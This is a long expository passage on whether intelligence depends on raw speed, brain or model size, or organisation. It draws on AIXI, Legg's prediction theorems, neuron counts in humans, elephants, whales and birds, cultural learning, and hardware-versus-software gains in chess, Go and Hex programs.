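No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and some of them never stop. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem that is more a definition than an algorithm. Its bounded version, AIXItl, is a real algorithm. You first choose a maximum program length l and a maximum time t per cycle:

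1. AIXItl goes through every possible mathematical proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overstate how much reward they will get.
2. It discards any that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps, and Hutter proved that no program within the limits can justify a higher claim, provided a short enough proof shows that the program does not overstate its claims. He concluded that if some machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl will too, but with its computing time multiplied by "an (unfortunately very large) constant factor". For a program of a million bits, smaller than a typical phone photograph, that factor has about 301,000 digits. The initial search through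 proofs takes far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl would be a good first program for Finney's genie computer. Its code is short, and Hutter specified it without a theory of how people think. The people who guessed "a few days" were therefore less naive than Finney supposed, at least about the programming. But someone would still have to give AIXItl experience and rewards, which would come from the outside world no faster than before. To pass a Turing test, it would first need to see a lot of human conversation.

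Many AI researchers believe that intelligence consists of many methods and a lot of knowledge. Hutter disagreed in theory, because AIXI is simple, but accepted that a practical system should have special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation. He also thought evolution might have put information into human genes that nobody could work out efficiently from a simple formula.

### A measure of intelligence that ignores speed

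AIXI is also the highest scorer on a well-known formal measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with limited total reward. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale that stops at 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment of three bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of ten bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second scores 0.1, whereas a specialist that earns nothing in the first and full marks in the second scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score below a very basic program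 that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change while the agent thinks. A mind that runs a million times faster but makes the same choices therefore gets the same score, so Vinge's fast dog would be no more intelligent than a slow one. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out computing resources, calling their inclusion "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward agents that learn from little data.

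The Legg–Hutter measure is still not evidence for organisation, because the score does not depend on how an agent arrives at its choices, and AIXI gets the top score by considering every possibility. Achille and Soatto object to leaving time out, because a system with unlimited time can solve any checkable problem by brute force without learning anything. They would measure success per unit of time or computation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) had already proposed a practical version of the Legg–Hutter measure that favours agents using fewer resources. Both faster methods and better-informed ones score higher on such measures.

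The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the universal computer used to measure complexity can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

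### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

AIXI is an elegant formula that no computer can run, and AIXItl is too slow to be practical. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that there is no elegant program that can predict almost anything, even with unlimited time and data. In his paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more.

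For any predictor, the proof constructs an endless sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier symbols. The program that generates this sequence is only the predictor plus a few extra lines. If the predictor is 500 bits long and the extra lines take 50, a 550-bit program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. So a predictor that learns every sequence generated by programs of up to 1,000 bits can't be only 500 bits long.

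"Complex" here means only that the predictor's shortest program is long, so this result doesn't prove that great intelligence requires elaborate organisation. Legg showed how to build an unsophisticated predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits and follows the ones that fit the data. To know how many programs to wait for, it needs one number, the count of those that go on producing output forever. Writing that number down takes about n bits, so it accounts for almost all of the predictor's complexity.

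The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor eventually learns every sequence that some program can generate using fewer than 2^n steps to compute the nth symbol. For these sequences, unlimited computation can replace all but a small, fixed amount of design. The predictor learns them by running an exponentially growing number of programs.

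The theorem also doesn't imply that a designer must understand the complexity. The program that trains a language model can be short because most of the information in the finished model comes from the training text, and the people who wrote the program have never looked at most of that text. This approach may fail on Legg's hardest sequences, though those are practically impossible to compute. Predicting them requires special information that a predictor can't learn by watching the sequence itself, and ordinary training data may not contain it.

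Legg also found that beyond a complexity of very roughly 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, powerful predictors exist but nobody can prove that any particular program is one. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers now build language models in roughly this way, training them first and testing them afterwards.

### Hard problems and small advantages

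Some problems become so much harder as they grow that extra speed hardly helps. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible routes. If a computer can only just check them all in a given time, one a million times faster can check all the routes for 24 cities in that time, but not for 25.

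The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue that machine intelligence will not suddenly race ahead of people. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can always copy itself, so it need never produce anything worse, and that it can also use more computers. Gwern thought the wider argument needed several doubtful assumptions, including that useful tasks demand exact answers to the hardest cases and that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.

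The second assumption often fails in competition. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This figure is only approximate, because chess ratings count a draw as half a win, but small advantages do add up over the moves of a game and the games of a match.

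The assumption that answers must be exact is weaker still. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. Gwern's essay describes many other ways round a hard problem, such as using a method that works well on typical cases or changing the problem to suit the machine, as warehouses do when they put barcodes on the floor for their robots. These examples show that hard problems need not hold machines back, but nearly all of them involve a change of method. A computer that simply checked every route could still handle only 24 cities after its million-fold speed-up.

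## What do brains show about size, speed and structure?

Brains are working systems that differ greatly in size and ability, so they offer a different kind of evidence from Levin search and AIXI, which are mostly too slow to run. Size alone is a poor guide to ability. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, and cows and horses have brains four or five times as large as a macaque monkey's.

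For decades, researchers tried to correct for this by comparing an animal's brain size with the usual size for its body weight. Humans rank first on this measure, with brains seven or eight times the usual size for a mammal of their weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on tests of cognition. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that body size is a distraction and that the number of neurons matters more.

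### Counting neurons

Her laboratory counts neurons by cutting a preserved brain into blocks and grinding each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. The researchers shake the liquid until it is uniform, add a dye that makes DNA glow, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so they can use the samples to estimate the number of cells in the whole block. They then use an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons.

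By this method, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Another 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back that helps control movement and contributes to cognition. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons.

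Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, applied the same method to one adult male African elephant. Its brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The researchers suggested that these neurons might be involved in using the trunk or communicating by very low sounds. The elephant's cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons.

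| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Capybara (a large rodent) | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |

The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara but more than twice as many neurons, because rodents with larger brains also have larger neurons, while primate neurons are hardly any larger in larger brains. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, whereas a primate brain is only 11 times as heavy. At the human brain's weight of 1.5 kg, a rodent brain would have 12 billion neurons and a typical primate brain 93 billion. Humans have an unusual number of neurons for a primate, but their 86 billion is close to the number predicted for a primate brain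 of that weight, so Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

These figures are imprecise. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the 86 billion figure comes from four men's brains and is consistent with a true male average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Errors of this size don't undermine the comparison with rodents, where the gap is sevenfold, but they matter when comparing humans with close relatives. Gorillas have an estimated eight or nine billion cortical neurons, and the lowest individual human count in those three studies was 7.2 billion.

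### Whales and crows

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) reported in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that long-finned pilot whales have an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as people have by the same kind of count. If correct, this is strong evidence against the neuron-count theory. They counted neurons in thin slices of cortex from ten whales killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands, then multiplied the neuron density by the cortex's volume.

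Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, then used the soup method on half the brain of one minke whale. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, whereas an earlier count from slices had put the species at 12.8 billion. They predicted about three billion for pilot whales, based on the relation between brain mass and neuron number, and attributed the earlier high figures to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study had counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The pilot whale study had counted an average of 198, so each neuron counted there represented almost 190 million in the final estimate.

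Herculano-Houzel co-wrote the recount, which confirmed her own prediction and covers a single animal. Sparse sampling also seems an incomplete explanation, because it should make some counts too high and others too low, but the counts for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion. Still, 3.2 billion is the count we would expect from the whale's land relatives, such as giraffes, and the two methods roughly agree on the minke's other brain cells. The low count is probably closer to the truth. Counting the same pilot whale brain both ways would be a better test.

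Birds, by contrast, have small brains and impressive abilities. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2023) judges the cognitive abilities of crows and parrots, whose brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, to be comparable to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Densely packed neurons are part of the explanation. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird brains* suggests that small, crowded neurons also communicate more easily and so process information faster.

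Neuron counts don't fully explain birds' cognitive performance, however. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, counted more than 300 million neurons on each side of a crow's pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to our cortex. The total of over 600 million is about a tenth of the six or seven billion in a chimpanzee's cortex. If crows really match chimpanzees, they do it with far fewer neurons. But the tests may be too easy to separate them, since two animals can pass the same tasks and still have different upper limits.

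Ströckens and colleagues also compared crows with ostriches, which have the largest brains of any bird but are not known for being clever. An ostrich's forebrain is about three times as heavy as a crow's and has a roughly similar number of neurons. The clearest difference was that crows had twice as many neurons in the associative areas, which combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or controlling movement. This supports the idea that the location of neurons matters as well as their number. But pigeons have far fewer pallial neurons than crows, and *Apes feathered apes and pigeons* (2017), a review of five areas of cognition, finds the abilities of pigeons, crows and primates much more alike than one would expect from their neuron counts.

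### Bigger and quicker people

Researchers can't dissolve the brains of living people to count their neurons, so studies of human differences mostly measure brain volume with scanners. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues compared the scans of about 13,600 adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with their scores on a short reasoning test. The correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the same year Simon Cox and colleagues, also using UK Biobank, combined four tests into a single measure of general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.28.

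A correlation of 0.2 means that brain volume accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores. If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would score higher about 56 per cent of the time. The correlation doesn't show that extra neurons help. Herculano-Houzel warned that her rule for comparing species need not hold within a single species, and in the five women's brains that Goriely discussed, the second lightest had the most neurons.

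She also cited an early study that found no significant link between brain size and ability within families, which would suggest that the link comes from differences between families, such as wealth or nutrition. But in 2019 James Lee and colleagues reported that, in a sample of about a thousand people that included many siblings, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.18 after they corrected for measurement error.

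Reaction times are more strongly related to test scores, at least in some studies. In 2001 Ian Deary and colleagues tested 900 Scots in their mid-fifties. The time people took to press a button when a signal appeared had a correlation of −0.31 with intelligence, so quicker people tended to score higher. When they had to choose the right button out of four, the correlation was −0.49, which corresponds to 24 per cent of the variation in scores. In a 2008 review of 172 studies, with more than 50,000 participants and many measures of mental speed, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon found an average correlation of about −0.24.

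Quick people tend to do better on intelligence tests, but it isn't clear that their speed is the reason. Many tests have a time limit, which rewards speed directly. Reaction time also includes noticing the signal, deciding and moving, and someone who concentrates well or has better-connected brain areas might do all of these sooner, in which case organisation would be producing the speed. The higher correlation for the four-button task fits this explanation, but it also fits a simple difference in speed that adds up over more steps.

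These studies also cover only a narrow range of speeds. One healthy adult may react twice as fast as another, but nobody reacts a thousand times as fast. The studies can show that small differences in speed go with modest differences in ability, but even a perfect correlation among ordinary people would not show what would happen to a person's thinking at a million times the normal rate.

### Toddlers, apes and lost explorers

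These comparisons all treat ability as a property of an individual brain. But people 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and no writing, mathematics or metal tools. More neurons can't explain what has changed since then, so perhaps much of human superiority comes from language and from knowledge that accumulates over generations.

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with children too young to have acquired most of this knowledge. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying somebody's solution to a puzzle or following a pointing gesture to find a reward.

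On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got 68 per cent right, and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children got 74 per cent right, chimpanzees 36 per cent and orangutans 33 per cent. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from each other, which they then use to acquire other knowledge and abilities.

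A child of that age has a brain more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, so the tie on physical tasks counts against the idea that size is enough. But the child's brain is also immature, and an adult would easily have beaten the apes. The social result is also open to doubt, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to learn from a different species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that hand-raised ravens, which also had to learn from humans, did about as well as the apes on a version of the same tests.

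The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the cultural argument in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He thinks individual people are not clever enough to work out how to survive in most of the places where people live. They copy methods from others, including steps whose purpose nobody understands, and small improvements add up over many generations. He argues that as useful knowledge accumulated, natural selection favoured brains that were better at acquiring it, so our large brains are partly a result of culture.

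One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived there and made food from nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared correctly. The explorers ground it into flour but did not follow the whole local procedure, and they wasted away while eating large amounts of it. They had ordinary human brains and strong motivation, and faster thinking would hardly have helped, because they could not have learned from observation in time which step they were missing.

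Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn to hold a conversation. Something about the human brain lets children absorb what others know. Still, Henrich's argument makes it much harder to infer how much a larger brain achieves by itself from what educated adults can do.

### More of the same, or better connected?

The case for scale is that evolution produced human intelligence by enlarging an old brain design. People have roughly two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, packed according to the same rules. Herculano-Houzel conjectured that ability might grow much faster than the number of neurons, because each one can combine with many others, or might jump once the number passes some threshold. Experiments give some support to the weaker claim that ability is related to the number of neurons. *Artificial selection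 on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined guppies bred for large or small brains. The large-brained fish had correspondingly more neurons, and earlier experiments had found cognitive differences between the large-brained and small-brained fish.

The evidence for scale has a serious gap because the counting method destroys every connection before anyone counts a cell. Two brains with the same number of neurons in each region would give identical counts even if their wiring were completely different. Herculano-Houzel accepted this, and wrote that particular arrangements of the brain could contribute alongside the large number of neurons. Individual neurons also differ between species. A minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and fewer points for receiving signals than a giraffe's, so a billion of one may not be equivalent to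 a billion of the other.

Elephants and ostriches show that having many neurons is not enough if they are in the wrong place. The pallium of birds is arranged mostly in clusters, without the six layers of a mammal's cortex, so the layers are not necessary for complex thought. The circuits may still be similar, and Güntürkün and colleagues list four features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately. One is a large number of associative neurons. The other three are kinds of organisation: an area for planning and self-control like our prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine, and a flexible working memory.

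Having many neurons in the right regions probably matters a great deal, though nobody knows how much our ancestors' brains were also rewired as they gained neurons. Either way, a brain with more neurons has more parts working together in one mind, which is different from running the same brain faster or adding separate minds. Vinge's dog had the same brain throughout, so the success of larger primate brains doesn't show that the dog would have learned anything.

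Some of the limits on brains also don't apply to machines. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy kept other primates from growing more neurons and that human ancestors somehow overcame it. Engineers can supply a machine with far more energy than any animal could eat. They can also change its size while keeping its design, or change its design while keeping its size, which biologists can hardly do with brains. Machines don't have to build up a culture from nothing, either. However well or badly a language model reasons, it gets much of the knowledge that Henrich thinks made people so capable from its training text.

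## In chess and Go, how much came from faster machines and how much from better programs?

In chess, an engineer can run one program on machines of different speeds, or different programs on one machine, and have them play each other. Chess also has an agreed scale of playing strength, so the results can be expressed as numbers.

The scale is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

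1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points gives 76 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player has a rating of around 1,500, and players above 2,000 are of national standard. The human record is Carlsen's 2,882.

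Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, so ratings from separate lists may not be comparable. The system also assumes that players can be put in order of strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one other and loses to another, the ratings can be meaningless.

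### What a faster machine buys

A traditional chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each one, and so on, which produces a tree of positions. When it reaches a chosen depth, it scores each position, for instance by counting the pieces. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move, until it has a value for every move it could make now.

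A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (one player's turn) further multiplies the number of positions by 35. Looking four half-moves further multiplies it by about 1.5 million. A machine that is a million times faster can therefore look just under four half-moves further in the same time, or about two moves by each player.

A program can search deeper on the same machine by skipping parts of the tree. Suppose it has found a safe move, then finds that the first reply it checks to another move wins its queen. It can reject that second move without looking at the other 34 replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. If the program always looked at the best moves first, it would need to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. Each half-move would then multiply the work by about six,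 and the million-fold speed-up would let the program search nearly eight half-moves deeper. Modern chess programs, usually called engines, also skip moves that merely look bad, at some risk of missing a good one.

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson measured how much deeper search improves play by having his chess machine Belle play against versions of itself that searched further ahead. Each extra half-move of search added about 200 Elo points on average. At that rate, a million-fold speed-up would add about 800 points with plain search and 1,600 with ideal pruning.

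But the gains from extra search shrink as programs get stronger. Ken Thompson saw this in programs rated above 2,000. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, gained about 300 points when the number of positions it searched per move doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, but only 79 when it doubled from two million to four million. The rating scale may partly explain the smaller gains, because two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, so further improvement hardly shows in the results.

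### Old programs on new machines

Historically, faster machines seem to have contributed more than better programs. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better programs.

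This is a correlation, however, and the later programs had both faster machines and better methods. The ratings of the best engines rose in almost a straight line from the mid-1960s to 2011, so anything else that grew steadily, including the calendar year, would also account for most of the variation. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing power improves performance. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical improvement came from computing power.

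Running programs on machines from a different era gives a more direct answer. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine from 2016, by letting it examine fewer and fewer positions. At the speed of an ordinary 486 home computer from 1994, it still played at a rating of about 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. By this estimate, better programs gave the same improvement as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. The test simulated the old computer's speed but not its small memory, so it probably overstates Stockfish's strength a little.

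The forum writer hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the opposite swap. Rebel 6, an engine from the mid-1990s, got about 200 times its original computing power and played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it about 941 rating points behind. That gave it a rating of 2,689 on the modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a Pentium from 1994. The faster hardware therefore closed 274 points of the 1,215-point gap between the old engine on the old machine and the new engine on the new one. By this reckoning, hardware accounted for 23 per cent of the progress and the program for 77 per cent.

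With so few draws, the margin of error is 63 points, so the hardware share could be from 17 to 28 per cent. The two starting ratings also come from different lists. If one list rates programs 100 points higher than the other, the gain from hardware could be 174 or 374 points instead of 274.

Over a shorter period, the split was more even. hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Home computers became about eight times faster between those years, and this speed-up alone gave the old version 189 points. That is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but only 30 per cent of the gap that Stockfish's developers measured.

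| Engines compared | Period | Hardware speed-up | Share from hardware | Share from program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | about 25 years | 200 times | 23% | 77% |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | about 8 years | 8 times | 30–50% | 50–70% |

In a 2013 survey, the researcher Katja Grace attributed a larger share of progress to hardware. She concluded that gains from better methods were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware in several fields, including chess and Go, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Software would then account for between a third and a half of the total. For the two games, Grace took a typical gain per doubling of hardware speed from the literature and credited software with the rest of the improvement. If that figure was too high for strong programs, she underestimated software's share.

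There may be no single correct split between hardware and software, because a better program can make better use of a faster machine. Rebel gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, whereas Stockfish 8 gained about 170 per tenfold increase between the speed of a 486 and that of a 2019 computer. The comparison is rough, since the tests differed, but it means hardware accounts for more of the improvement if you change the program before the machine.

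We can also compare the programs by how much computation each needs to play equally well. Stockfish 13 was about level with Rebel when it examined 20,000 positions a move and Rebel examined 16 million, 800 times as many. That ratio applies only at Rebel's level of play. Nobody has measured how many positions Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full strength, but the number could be enormous, because the gains from examining more positions shrink.

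The swaps also leave out the computation that went into developing the programs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Most of the ideas come from people, but the testers need vast numbers of games to find out which ones add a few points. They could hardly have done this with 1994 computers, so some of the 77 per cent that hippke credits to the program also depended on fast machines.

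### Fewer positions, better chosen

Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Kasparov, who could consider a few at most, lost their 1997 match by only one point. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported that Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and DeepMind's new program, AlphaZero, only 80,000. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game.

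AlphaZero evaluates each position with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. Its search, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions one at a time. At each step it favours moves that have done well so far, along with moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. After the search, the program prefers the move it has tried most often.

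AlphaZero also uses the same search to train its network. It starts with random parameters and plays against itself. After each batch of games, the network learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. The improved network then makes the search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero examined about 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish, but it did far more arithmetic on each one and ran on specialised chips, so the difference in positions doesn't measure the difference in computation. Training AlphaZero also took a huge amount of computation. The comparison does show that positions per second, the usual measure of a chess machine's speed, is a poor way to compare the strength of engines with different designs.

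Go has more legal moves than chess, and it is harder to tell who is winning, so traditional search had done poorly. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation in the strength of Go programs, compared with 88 per cent in chess. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 points, similar to the gain in chess. Some of the other large gains in Go came from new methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search in 2006.

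DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Without search, when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. But the network alone was only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015.

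AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than the version that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, although it played on four of Google's specialised chips and the older program had used 48. It learned only from games against itself, whereas the older version had also learned from human games. Its better design and its training made up for having less hardware.

A smaller experiment measures the effect of search more exactly. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.3 million parameters by AlphaZero's method, using eight graphics processors for two and a half days. The network then used different amounts of search in games against limited versions of Stockfish 13.

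| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The parameters stayed the same, so the extra steps alone took the program from roughly the level of a club player to above any human rating. Braun's scale comes from games between engines, so the comparison with people is loose. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points. This may be partly because at the two largest budgets the program ran several searches of the same tree in parallel, which gives each search slightly less information.

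This is good evidence that a finished system can gain a great deal from more steps, provided it has a method for using them. If the network evaluated the same position 100,000 times, it would produce the same move every time. More steps help because the search gives the network new positions, compares the results and returns to the doubtful ones, and that procedure is part of the program's organisation.

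### Training longer or searching longer

Developers of both game programs and language models can use extra computing power for training or for search. Jones measured how the two compare in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each pair of versions played 1,024 games, and the best versions also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9. He then varied the number of positions searched per move on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512.

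With ten times as much training, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a network that examines 20 positions a move could match one that examines 300 if it had ten times the training. With a hundred times the training, it would need to examine only one or two, and the search could be cut no further. Cutting the search from 512 positions to one would take about 200 times as much training.

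Jones had expected longer thinking to take much less computation than longer training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the rates were so close. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. But a program is trained once and searches on every move, so longer training takes less computation overall if the program will play many games.

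Jones also found that strength rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it levelled off near perfect play. At that rate, a program with twice the training compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. The odds would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. Jones suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its training, but he said the match should be treated as a coincidence unless it was also found in other games.

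His exchange rate is for Hex alone, a simple game that networks can play perfectly after three hours of training on a single graphics card. Each network's strength levels off as its search grows, so the rate can't hold indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rises smoothly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but at a different rate from Hex. The exchange rate between training and search may well differ between games too.

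### Playing without search

If training can replace search, a network might play strong chess without looking ahead. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions. The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which many writers have called grandmaster level.

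Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this label goes beyond the evidence. The same program was rated only 2,299 in a tournament among engines. Online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and no network of this kind has played people at the slow pace of serious tournaments. Even 2,299 is far above an average club player's rating.

The strongest networks without search now come from a better design. Monroe and colleagues built Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate as the pieces move. It reached a rating of 2,374 with a single pass per move, 75 points above the DeepMind program, and used about 56 times less arithmetic. A slower version that evaluates every legal move reached 2,466. The two teams used different training data, so the design may not explain the whole difference. In a controlled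 test with small networks, though, Chessformer's way of relating squares added 83 points over the simplest alternative, or matched it with about 60 per cent of the computation.

These networks play without search, but their training depends on it, which moves much of the computation from the game to the creation of the training data. DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish, and Chessformer learned from games in which a similar network searched 600 positions a move.

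Imitating a searching program may not be the best preparation for playing without search, so Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further in games against itself. Its score on a set of chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and it played about as well as before or slightly better. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual games, so training that improves one measurable skill can make a program worse at chess overall.

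The best engines still combine a network with search. Stockfish now uses alpha-beta pruning with a small neural network to score positions (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3,652 and that of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, as 3,444.

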